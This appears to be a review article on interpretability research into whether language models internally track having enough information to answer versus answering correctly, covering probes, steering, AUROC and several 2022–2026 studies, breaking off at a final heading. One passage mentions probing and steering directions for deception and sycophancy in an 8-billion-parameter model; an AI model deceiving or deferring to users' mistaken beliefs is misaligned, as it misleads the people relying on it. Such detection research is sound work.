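# Having Enough to Answer and Being Right: Two Internal Signals in Language Models

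## What "enough to answer" and "right" mean, and how they are read from a model

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. People use them to answer questions, often about documents, search results or video supplied with the question. A model may lack the information it needs to answer, or it may have the information and still answer wrongly. Since about 2022, researchers have looked inside models for signs of each problem. A *sufficiency signal* is anything inside a model that tracks whether it has enough to answer the question, whatever it then answers. A *correctness signal* is anything inside a model that tracks whether its answer is, or will be, right. An overseer who could tell which problem a model had would know whether to fetch more evidence or check the answer. Most of the experiments use open models with 2 to 30 billion parameters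 (the adjustable numbers that training sets). These are far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026, and the results may not carry over.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the question "What country does Ali live in?" Suppose the true answer is France. Telling the model that Ali lives in Paris isn't enough to settle the question, because Ali could live in Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille settles it, because no train runs to Marseille from Paris, Texas.

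| Text supplied | Model's answer | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Paris and the train | France | enough and right |
| Paris and the train | United States | enough and wrong |
| Paris only | France | not enough and right |
| Paris only | United States | not enough and wrong |

"France" is a good guess from the first sentence alone. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the supplied text was insufficient. Some of these correct answers came from memory of the training data. Others were to questions with few possible replies, such as yes-or-no questions, where a random guess is right half the time. The models also gave wrong answers when the text was sufficient, usually more often than they declined to answer. A language model sorted the texts into sufficient and insufficient, and its labels agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test items,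 so a few of the mismatches between sufficiency and correctness are labelling errors.

### Three meanings of sufficiency

"Enough to answer" has at least three meanings in this research, so the results of experiments that use different meanings can seem to conflict when they do not.

*Answerability* is a property of the input, so it can be judged without running a model. An input is answerable if a determinate answer exists or follows from the text supplied. Joren and colleagues say a question with an accompanying text has sufficient context if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. "Plausible" means an answer of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a document that contains a mistake can be sufficient, and a model that faithfully repeats the mistake has enough to answer but is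 wrong. When no text comes with the question, answerability depends on the question alone. A question with a false premise, such as one asking why something happened that never did, has no right answer.

*Evidence readiness* means having enough to answer at a given moment. A question about a film may be answerable from the whole film but not from its first ten seconds. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) studies models that watch video as it arrives. Its labels come from timestamps that mark where the evidence for each question appears. In its fixed-length clips, a question counts as ready only when the frames shown run from the start of the earliest piece of evidence to the end of the last. If the question is what colour an object is, and the object has not yet appeared, the model is not ready, even if it strongly expects a particular colour. Timestamps are an imperfect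 guide because they mark when the answer is visible, and a viewer may be able to work it out sooner.

*Model-relative sufficiency* is how likely a particular model is to answer correctly from the information it is given and what it already knows, so the same information can be enough for one model but not for another. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) call the question plus the evidence so far an evidence state, x. They define its sufficiency as the success probability p\*(x), the chance that an answer drawn from the model is correct, and estimate it by drawing several answers and taking the fraction that are correct.

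This third meaning, model-relative sufficiency, is the closest to correctness. If each answer scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, then p\*(x) is the average score over all the answers the model might give from x. Before the model picks an answer, no forecast of correctness based on x can beat p\*(x). A perfect signal of model-relative sufficiency and a perfect advance signal of correctness are therefore the same number. They can differ only after the model has picked an answer, and only in states where p\*(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so that some of the possible answers are right and others wrong. Answerability and readiness are not tied to correctness in this way, because neither label changes when the model answers wrongly.

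### Probes, directions and steering

As a language model processes text, it computes a vector called a *hidden state* at every layer and token position. In most of these models, the vector has thousands of entries. Experiments on sufficiency usually use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), to follow what happens from layer to layer inside a network. The usual form, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives it in a review of interpretability methods, is

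ŷ = g(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w a vector of weights, b a constant and g a function that turns the result into a prediction. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit a set of labelled examples, and the researcher then tests the probe on examples it has not met. The weight vector w is a *direction*: a hidden state scores high if it lies far along w.

There is a simpler way to get a direction. Average the hidden states of all the examples that have the property, average those of all the examples that lack it, and subtract:

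θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

This *difference of means* requires no fitting. The score of a new example is the dot product of θ with its hidden state.

Both methods assume that the property varies along a straight line in the space of hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many cases where this holds and several where it fails, such as some models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle. The choice of label can matter as much as the geometry. The survey describes a study of a small model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. A weak probe may therefore mean that the researcher labeled the property in the wrong terms, which is a risk with a term as vague as "enough".

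A probe's high accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it, since a hidden state may contain information from earlier processing that no later step uses. Yonatan Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) makes the general point that a probe's success is much easier to establish than what follows from it. The probe may also be picking up something trivial. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five small Qwen2.5 models to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. For factual questions, the probes became informative very early, at about 7% of the model's depth. But in nine of the eleven factual settings, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probes at that layer.

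*Steering* tests whether a model uses a property, not just whether its hidden states encode it. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states as the model runs and checks whether its behaviour changes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scale each direction so that one unit moves the average example without the property onto the average example with it, and they try multiples from −2 to 2. The best direction for detecting a property need not be the best for steering it. In their tests on one 8-billion-parameter model, fitted probes were better at detecting deception and differences of means were better at steering it. The same held for recognising high-stakes situations, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy, meaning deference to a user's mistaken belief. A failed steering attempt is therefore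 weak evidence that the model does not use the property, because another direction for it might have worked.

Researchers usually measure a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compare probes with different scales without choosing a threshold. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not give an overseer a threshold that will work on new data.

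### Confidence measured from the outside

Anyone with access to a model's output probabilities can measure confidence without examining its hidden states. *Answer-confidence* is the probability the model gives to the words of its own answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) computes it as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and adds a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are at the first token. One weakness is that answer-confidence depends on wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model divides probability between them, so it can give a low probability to each of several phrasings of an answer it would rarely get wrong.

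*Stated confidence* is what the model reports when asked how confident it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is typical. It shows a question and the model's earlier answer, then asks the model to pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The reply depends heavily on the form of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a decision to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and two points off for a wrong one. Correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in about a quarter of those cases the model passed when answering could gain or lose points.

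Researchers often judge confidence by its *calibration*, or how closely it matches accuracy. When confidence is well calibrated, answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. But well-calibrated confidence can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern on 842 questions. They converted the model's stated confidence labels to probabilities and compared them with a measure based on agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error, but it was only half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones because it stayed near the model's average accuracy.

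### P(IK) and P(True)

For language models, the distinction between having enough to answer and being right goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. The paper studied models of up to 52 billion parameters and defined two self-assessments. P(True) is the model's estimate, made after an answer is given, of the probability that the answer is right. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is its estimate of whether it knows the answer, made before any answer is given and without reference to one. Kadavath and colleagues described P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model.

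P(True) is the probability a model gives to (A) when, after answering a question, it is shown the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. With no worked examples in the prompt, the values clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. They improved when the prompt included examples and, on short-answer tasks, also when the model saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. Answers that then scored above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers overall.

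To build P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then trained the model, with an added output, to predict the label from the question alone. The target is the share of sampled answers that are right, so P(IK) estimates model-relative sufficiency. Because training changed the whole model, P(IK) is not a probe in the strict sense, and its success cannot show that the original model already held the signal in readable form. Some later researchers use the name more loosely. Wagner's P(IK) is the model's reply when asked directly whether it can answer correctly, without any such training.

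The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. After training on trivia alone, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming problems and 0.61 on a word-prediction task. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant evidence, although the training prompts never had. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Hints for mathematics problems raised it too, though misleading hints raised it less than hints that led to the right answer.

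Kadavath and colleagues raised two problems that remain unresolved. First, a model can succeed often through luck rather than knowledge. Asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, even if it doesn't know what a composite number is. Second, P(IK) might mostly measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what this model knows. To check, the researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only A got right and 0.41 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. Each model did have some information about itself, but the gaps of 0.05 and 0.07 are small enough that P(IK) could still depend mainly on general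 difficulty.

### How one signal can pass for the other

Suppose a model replies to 100 questions, 20 of which are unanswerable. Of the 80 answerable ones, it gets 40 right and 40 wrong. A perfect sufficiency score would give all 80 answerable questions the same high value and the 20 unanswerable ones a low value, so it would not show which of the 80 answers were right.

The same score can be used to separate the 40 right answers from the other 60 cases, which are 20 unanswerable questions and 40 wrong answers. This gives 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs. In 800 of them, a right answer is paired with an unanswerable question, and the score always ranks the right answer higher. The other 1,600 pair a right answer with a wrong one. These are all ties, and each counts as half, which adds another 800. The AUROC is therefore 1,600 / 2,400, or 0.67. A researcher who did not know where the score came from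 could report this as a modest correctness signal.

The reverse confusion is worse, because a perfect correctness score separates the 80 answerable questions from the 20 unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.75. The score gives the 40 right answers a high value and all the rest the same low one. Pairing each answerable question with each unanswerable one makes 1,600 pairs. The score correctly ranks the 800 pairs that contain a right answer and ties on the other 800. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 1,200 / 1,600.

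Both figures rise as models become more accurate. If the model answers 70 of the 80 answerable questions correctly, the perfect sufficiency score separates right answers from the rest at 0.83, and the perfect correctness score detects answerability at 0.94. With a very accurate model, it would be hard to tell from the pooled figures whether there were two entirely separate signals or only one.

Comparing the classes in pairs separates the two signals. The perfect sufficiency score drops to 0.5 when right answers to answerable questions are compared with wrong ones, and the perfect correctness score drops to 0.5 when wrong answers are compared with unanswerable questions. Wagner's experiment therefore keeps right answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions separate.

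General difficulty can still confound the comparison of right with wrong, because hard questions attract wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tests across questions, where a probe can do well by recognising the hard ones, from tests between two answers to the same question, where that doesn't help. The second kind also separates correctness from sufficiency more cleanly. If the question and the evidence are the same, sufficiency is the same in all three senses, so a score that ranks the right answer above the wrong one must depend on something else. Such a test needs hidden states from after the model has begun to answer, since the two cases are identical before that point.

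### Perpendicular directions can give related scores

Some researchers compare directions instead of scores. They train a probe for each of two properties and compute the cosine of the angle between the probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosines are often near zero. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine below 0.04 between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compares six properties in five models, finds average cosines below 0.06, and concludes that the properties are structurally independent.

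A small cosine is not enough to support that conclusion. As Lee and colleagues note, nearly all pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A researcher would see a value near zero if the two probes had nothing in common, but also if each had detected a different trace of the same thing.

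For example, suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is z + e₁ and another is z + e₂, where z, e₁ and e₂ are independent and have equal variance. One probe reads the first coordinate and the other reads the second, so their directions are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. But both scores contain z. Their covariance is the variance of z, and each score's variance is twice that, so their correlation is 0.5. If z were the general difficulty of the question, a "sufficiency" probe and a "correctness" probe could have perpendicular directions and still give correlated scores across a test set.

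The ordinary cosine ignores how the hidden states are actually distributed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, put the distribution back in with a weighted version,

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) · √(w₂ᵀΣw₂)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores, and in the example above it gives 0.5. Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements in a 70-billion-parameter model and asked how well each probe would work on the others' data. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in that transfer, the ordinary cosine for 56%. In some of their simulations the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 1%.

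In the six-property comparison, a single shared component explained 68 to 97% of the variance in the raw differences of means. The researchers interpreted it as a general sign that someone had altered the prompt. The trained probes left out this component and kept what was specific to each property. This helps distinguish the six properties, but makes the angles between the probes a poor measure of how much the properties share.

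## Directions that mark unanswerable questions in reading tasks

The simplest test for a sufficiency signal is a reading task in which a model gets a question and a passage that may or may not contain the answer. One item in SQuAD 2.0, a widely used dataset that draws on Wikipedia, pairs the question "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?" with a passage on the styles that came before it. This passage is relevant but doesn't contain the answer. Each item in the dataset is labeled as answerable or unanswerable.

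In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three open models of 11 to 30 billion parameters on such items. Besides SQuAD, they used Natural Questions, which collects real Google queries, and MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs. For the unanswerable versions of these two datasets, they supplied paragraphs that were close in meaning to the question but did not answer it. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it declined with the share of its refusals that were justified, on a scale from 0 to 100.

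With a plain prompt, the models tried to answer most of the unanswerable questions. Flan-UL2, with 20 billion parameters, scored 46 on SQuAD, 14 on Natural Questions and 7 on MuSiQue. Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised these scores to 92, 84 and 67. Slobodkin and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on 800 examples, using last-layer hidden states at the first token of the reply. It scored 90, 87 and 78 with the plain prompt and almost the same with the hint, so the hidden states contained information about answerability even when the model tried to answer anyway. The last layer is only one step from the output, though, so the classifier may have picked up the small probability that the model gave to declining. When the researchers kept several candidate replies instead of only the most probable one, the lower-ranked candidates often included one saying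 that the question was unanswerable.

Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether Flan-UL2 used the information about answerability in its hidden states. They computed the smallest change to those states on SQuAD that stops any linear classifier from recovering answerability. They then applied it as the model produced the first token of its reply. F1 for declining fell from 50.1 to 31.2. On answerable questions, exactly correct answers fell from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure did some general damage but mainly affected declining. This is causal evidence, though it comes from one model and one dataset.

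### A single direction for each model

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, replaced the trained classifier with a difference of means. For each layer ℓ and token position p they computed

v(ℓ,p) = μ(unanswerable) − μ(answerable),

where each μ is an average hidden state at that layer and position. The positions are the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. By then the model has processed the whole passage and question.

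This gives one candidate direction for every layer and position, and the researchers chose among them by steering. Their prompt asks the model to check whether the passage answers the question and to reply "unanswerable" if it does not. They added each candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and position, and measured the log-odds that the reply would start with "un", the first token of that word:

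ψ = average of log [p(un) / (1 − p(un))].

The chosen direction is the candidate with the highest ψ. In Llama-3-8B it came from layer 16 of 32 for every dataset, and in Gemma-3-12B from layer 26 or 27 of 48. A new question counts as unanswerable if its score along this direction exceeds a threshold.

Lavi and colleagues used the same three datasets as Slobodkin and colleagues, plus RepLiQA, whose documents cover material absent from the web so that a model cannot answer from memory. Each dataset supplied 1,200 examples for computing directions, 800 for choosing the direction and threshold, and 2,000 for testing, half of them answerable. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the two classes. The figures for other datasets are averages over all twelve pairings of a source dataset with a different test dataset.

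| Method | Llama, same dataset | Llama, other datasets | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 87 | 66 | 88 | 69 |
| Direction, original threshold | 84 | 69 | 82 | 73 |
| Direction, new threshold for each dataset | n/a | 82 | n/a | 79 |

The trained classifier does better than the direction on its own dataset, but its performance drops more on another. Most of the direction's advantage there comes from using a new threshold. Lavi and colleagues found that, with its original threshold, the direction from SQuAD flagged 98% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions in Llama, but also 84% of the answerable ones. With a threshold chosen on labelled MuSiQue examples, it classified about 77% of each correctly. The order of the scores carried over to MuSiQue, but the threshold had to change. The trained classifier got no new threshold, so the comparison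 between 82 and 66 is uneven.

How much the direction improves on simply asking the model also depends on the model and the reading task. With the prompt that invites the reply "unanswerable", Gemma's replies scored 62 on RepLiQA, against 89 for the direction. On MuSiQue they scored 79, against 76. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *You Only Pass Once*, where they asked Qwen2.5-7B directly whether the passage contained enough information. On SQuAD, its replies and a difference-of-means direction were both right 86% of the time. On one version of MuSiQue, its replies were right 59% of the time, against 79% for the direction.

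Luo and colleagues confirmed that difference-of-means directions transfer well. Their direction's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 80.2% on new datasets, while two systems they trained to make the same judgement lost 16 and 22 points. Again, only the direction got a new threshold, this time the median score on the new dataset. Using the median requires no labels, but it works because exactly half the questions were unanswerable, and an overseer would not know that proportion in practice.

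AUROC avoids the problem because it needs no threshold. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained ordinary linear probes on six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. Probes trained on SQuAD reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 on MuSiQue, and those trained on MuSiQue reached 0.77 to 0.90 on SQuAD. Fitted classifiers can therefore transfer between reading tasks too, and the threshold probably caused part of their sharp drop in the earlier comparisons. In this experiment, each MuSiQue question appeared once with a sufficient text and once with an insufficient one, and a classifier given only word frequencies did no better than chance, so wording does not explain the result.

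Errors in the labels limit all these scores. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 cases where the direction's prediction didn't match the label, and judged the prediction to be wrong in 53. In another 26, the label was wrong. For instance, one passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine, but the question "Where is the ileum located in the body?" was labeled "unanswerable". Most of the rest had ambiguous or ungrammatical wording, or an answer that appeared in the passage without a clear link to the question.

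### Steering towards abstention

Lavi and colleagues then added the chosen direction to the hidden states at strengths from −2 to 2. At strength 2, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At −2, they abstained on 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones. The direction clearly affects what the models do, but some effect of this kind was to be expected, because the researchers had picked it from all the candidates for making the word "unanswerable" more likely. The result also doesn't show whether steering made the models treat the passage as insufficient or triggered the reply "unanswerable" at a later step, regardless of what they had computed about the passage.

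Other steering experiments had weaker effects. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, mainly studied questions that break a formal rule, such as a request to divide by zero. A single direction separated these from answerable questions in 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, with an average AUROC of 0.94. Steering four smaller models along such directions made them object to valid programming questions 22 to 37 percentage points more often than steering in a random direction did. On SQuAD passages, the difference was only 4 to 24 points. Du and Hu could not measure on SQuAD whether steering made models answer questions they would have declined, because the models hardly ever declined. The prompt may explain much of the difference from the results of Lavi and colleagues, who gave their models an explicit way to abstain.

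The strength of steering also matters, since strong enough steering disrupts everything a model does. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) set the strength so that predictions on unrelated text were disturbed by a fixed amount. They steered three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters towards "unknown" on factual questions without a passage. They then drew five extra answers to each question and considered cases where the model never gave the right answer. Steering at this modest strength worked mainly where the model's wrong answers already varied. It raised abstention by 18 to 44 points when the model repeated its original wrong answer at most twice in the five extra answers, but by only 2 to 5 points when the model repeated it four or five times.

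### Questions without a passage

A direction found in reading tasks might respond only to a mismatch between question and passage. Lavi and colleagues tested this by applying their direction to two collections of questions without passages. SelfAware mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no settled answer, such as philosophical puzzles and matters of taste. CREPE contains questions from online forums, some with false premises. With thresholds reset for each collection, F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE. Without new thresholds, it fell to 46 to 57 on SelfAware and 36 to 46 on CREPE. Some of the signal carries over to questions with no settled answer, but much less carries over to questions with false premises.

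SelfAware is a weak test, however. Its answerable questions come from existing quizzes and its unanswerable ones were collected separately, so the two groups differ in style. Kamiński and colleagues separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 using only word frequencies. After they removed everything in the hidden states that word frequencies could predict, probes still reached 0.81 to 0.92, so style does not explain the whole signal. The transfer result of Lavi and colleagues is stronger evidence than a probe trained on SelfAware, because their direction came from SQuAD and could not have been fitted to SelfAware's style. That direction could still score philosophical questions highly for some reason other than their lack of an answer.

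The same caution applies to Llama 3.1 8B's results on SelfAware, because abstention on this dataset is a poor measure of whether a model acts on answerability. At layer 15, a linear probe trained on SelfAware classifies questions as answerable or unanswerable with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 97.4%, yet the model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. This gap does not establish that the model registers the lack of an answer and ignores it, since some unanswerable questions can be discussed without making anything up, such as whether mathematics is invented or discovered. The model also abstains on 27% of the answerable questions (641 of 2,337), but many of those are trivia that a model of this size may not know, so declining them can be sensible.

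The projections onto the difference-of-means direction are also hard to reconcile with a simple link between that direction and Llama's behaviour. On average, the unanswerable questions that Llama answered lie slightly further towards the unanswerable end than those it declined. In the plots of Slobodkin and colleagues, unanswerable questions that a model answered lay between the answerable ones and those it declined. A 3-billion-parameter model labelled Llama's behaviour, with a human check of only 15 replies. The experiment shows that a classifier can use Llama's hidden states to separate SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions, but it included no steering and leaves open whether Llama uses the direction.

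It is also unclear whether different kinds of unanswerable question share one direction. In the experiments of Kamiński and colleagues, SelfAware probes scored 0.46 to 0.57 on mathematics problems with missing information, which is close to chance. After the correction for word frequencies, the score rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether the kinds are separate. They also tested conversations in which a user reveals a task's requirements one message at a time. Probes from single questions, applied without retraining, usually marked these conversations as complete one or two messages too early. A signal that works on a finished passage may therefore not show whether more information is still to come.

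### Correctness and context in the same models

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, looked for both kinds of information in the same models, which had 3 to 13 billion parameters. To predict correctness, they trained classifiers on hidden states at the first token of the reply to trivia questions asked without a supplied document. At the best layer, the classifiers were right 68 to 79% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 57 to 74% of the time, so the gain was sometimes small. Features computed by converting the intermediate hidden states into next-word probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85.

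For the second measure, Liu and colleagues gave four of the models correct documents, copies with the right answer replaced by a wrong one, and irrelevant documents. Their score rises when the reply's hidden states resemble the parts of the document that the model attended to most. It falls when the model's feed-forward layers, which store much of its memorised knowledge, do more to change the predicted word. The correct document scored higher than the altered one in 79% of cases and higher than the irrelevant one in 84%. The models' stated confidence was higher for the correct document than for the altered one only about 20% of the time. Ties probably explain much of that low figure, because a model that reports 90 for both documents counts as failing.

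The altered document helps separate sufficiency from correctness. It is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition because it contains a plausible answer, but a model that trusts it will be wrong. An irrelevant document is insufficient. Liu and colleagues' score changes with both sufficiency and correctness, so a low value could mean that the evidence is misleading or that there is none. They also measured correctness without documents and never compared the two signals on the same questions.

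The experiments on passages have a related gap because they use only two classes, answerable and unanswerable questions. Slobodkin and colleagues fitted classifiers to these classes, while Lavi and colleagues and Luo and colleagues fitted directions. When the model is accurate, a correctness signal could produce much the same result. Flan-UL2, for example, answered 87% of SQuAD's answerable questions exactly right. If it was never right on the unanswerable ones, a perfect correctness score would detect answerability with an AUROC of about 0.94, roughly what a good answerability probe reaches on its own dataset. To tell the two signals apart, an experiment would need to treat wrong answers to answerable questions as a third class.

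## An experiment with right answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions

In July 2026, Wagner published an experiment that includes this third class. It used five open models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B. Each model answered questions without a passage. Wagner then sorted the questions into answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

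### The questions and the grading

The questions came from SelfAware, a dataset introduced by Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* They collected 2,858 candidates for its unanswerable class from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that all three annotators judged unanswerable. They examined 100 of these by hand and found that 27 were matters of taste, such as whether one would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea. Of the rest, 25 concerned unsettled science, 23 were philosophical, 15 asked about an imagined future, and 10 were mathematics problems with too many unknowns.

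Yin and colleagues took the 2,337 answerable questions from three existing datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions. Of these, 1,487 came from SQuAD, where people wrote each question about a particular passage. SelfAware leaves the passage out, so some of these questions are unclear on their own. When Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4, it answered only about 43% of the answerable questions correctly.

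Wagner drew 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions for each model (120 of each for the smallest Qwen) and asked for an answer in a few words. An answer counted as right if it matched one of the accepted forms. The two smallest models got 28 to 30% of the answerable questions right and Llama got 42%, so the class of right answers contained only about 40 questions for each of the smallest models and about 60 for Llama. Matching can mark a correct answer as wrong because of unusual wording, which would make the right and wrong classes look more alike than they are. Wagner did not have people check the grading.

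### What each score separates

Wagner compared answer-confidence with linear probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token, at layers 40, 60 and 80% of the way through each model. The table shows the range across the five models, with the best of the three depths for correctness.

| Source of the score | Right against wrong answers | Answerable against unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
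| Answer-confidence | Averages 0.82 to 1.03 standard deviations apart | AUROC 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Hidden states | AUROC 0.59 to 0.88 | AUROC 0.97 to 0.99 |

Answer-confidence was clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions poorly, even though Wagner trained a classifier on it for that purpose. The AUROC for this task was 0.56 for Gemma, 0.67 for Llama and 0.54 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the largest of the five models. Larger models did not do consistently better.

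The probes' results on answerability are too high for a correctness signal alone to explain. If a model gets a share *a* of the answerable questions right, a perfect correctness score ranks that share above every unanswerable question and ties on the rest. Its AUROC for answerability is therefore

a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2.

For Llama, with *a* = 0.42, this comes to 0.71. The probe reached 0.99, so it must have picked up something other than correctness. The experiments with accurate models on SQuAD passages could not show this.

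The class averages show the same thing. The next table gives them for Gemma, in standard deviations from the average for wrong answers.

| Class | Answer-confidence | Answerability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.19 | −1.76 |

The three averages form an upside-down L, with wrong answers at the corner, on a graph of the probe's score (vertical axis) against confidence (horizontal axis). Right and wrong answers differ almost only in confidence, while wrong answers and unanswerable questions differ greatly in the probe's score and very little in confidence. The averages for the other four models form the same shape.

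In Gemma and two of the Qwen models, confidence was slightly higher on unanswerable questions than on wrong answers. The question about space and the sea suggests how this can happen. It has two obvious replies, and a model that must reply in a few words can give one of them a high probability, although neither is correct.

### A probe trained without wrong answers

The training labels partly produced the L shape. The answerability probe was trained with both right and wrong answers labeled "answerable", which pushed the two classes together. Wagner therefore trained a second probe on only right answers and unanswerable questions. In that data, the model got every answerable question right, so the probe could have learned either answerability or correctness. If it had learned correctness, it would have scored wrong answers like unanswerable questions.

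The probe scored wrong answers much more like right answers than like unanswerable questions. On a scale where unanswerable questions average 0 and right answers average 1, wrong answers averaged between 0.71 and 0.85. The probe separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 in every model. Because the training labels did not force this result, it is the best evidence in the experiment that the hidden states contain an answerability signal distinct from correctness.

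The separation is less clean than in the L shape, however. The second probe also ranked right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 in Gemma and 0.70 in the largest Qwen. The average position of wrong answers fell as the models grew:

| Model | Position of wrong answers | Wrong answers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.85 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 51 |
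| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.71 | 46 |

Five models with a few dozen wrong answers each are too few to establish a trend. If the pattern continued in larger models, probes trained this way on frontier models, which are far larger than these five, would mix the two properties more.

### Correctness in the hidden states

Hidden states also contain information about correctness. Wagner trained probes to separate right from wrong answers, and they reached an AUROC of 0.74 in Gemma, 0.59 in the smallest Qwen model, 0.83 and 0.86 in the two larger Qwen models, and 0.88 in Llama. Answer-confidence tracks correctness and mostly misses answerability, but hidden states contain information about both. The experiment therefore doesn't show a strict double dissociation, in which each measure would track one property and miss the other.

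Some overlap was inevitable because a model computes its output probabilities from its last hidden states. The comparison is also uneven, since a hidden state has thousands of entries and answer-confidence has only a couple of numbers. The narrower result that bears on separate signals is that one direction in the hidden states tracks answerability and changes little with correctness.

The correctness probes may work partly by using features of the questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, examined probes that predict a model's errors before it answers. On one dataset of facts, Llama 3 8B got nearly all or nearly none of the questions right in many subject areas, so a probe could do well from the subject alone. SelfAware may allow a similar shortcut, because its answerable questions come from three datasets.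 If these differ in difficulty, a probe could predict some of the errors by identifying which dataset a question came from.

### What the wording gives away

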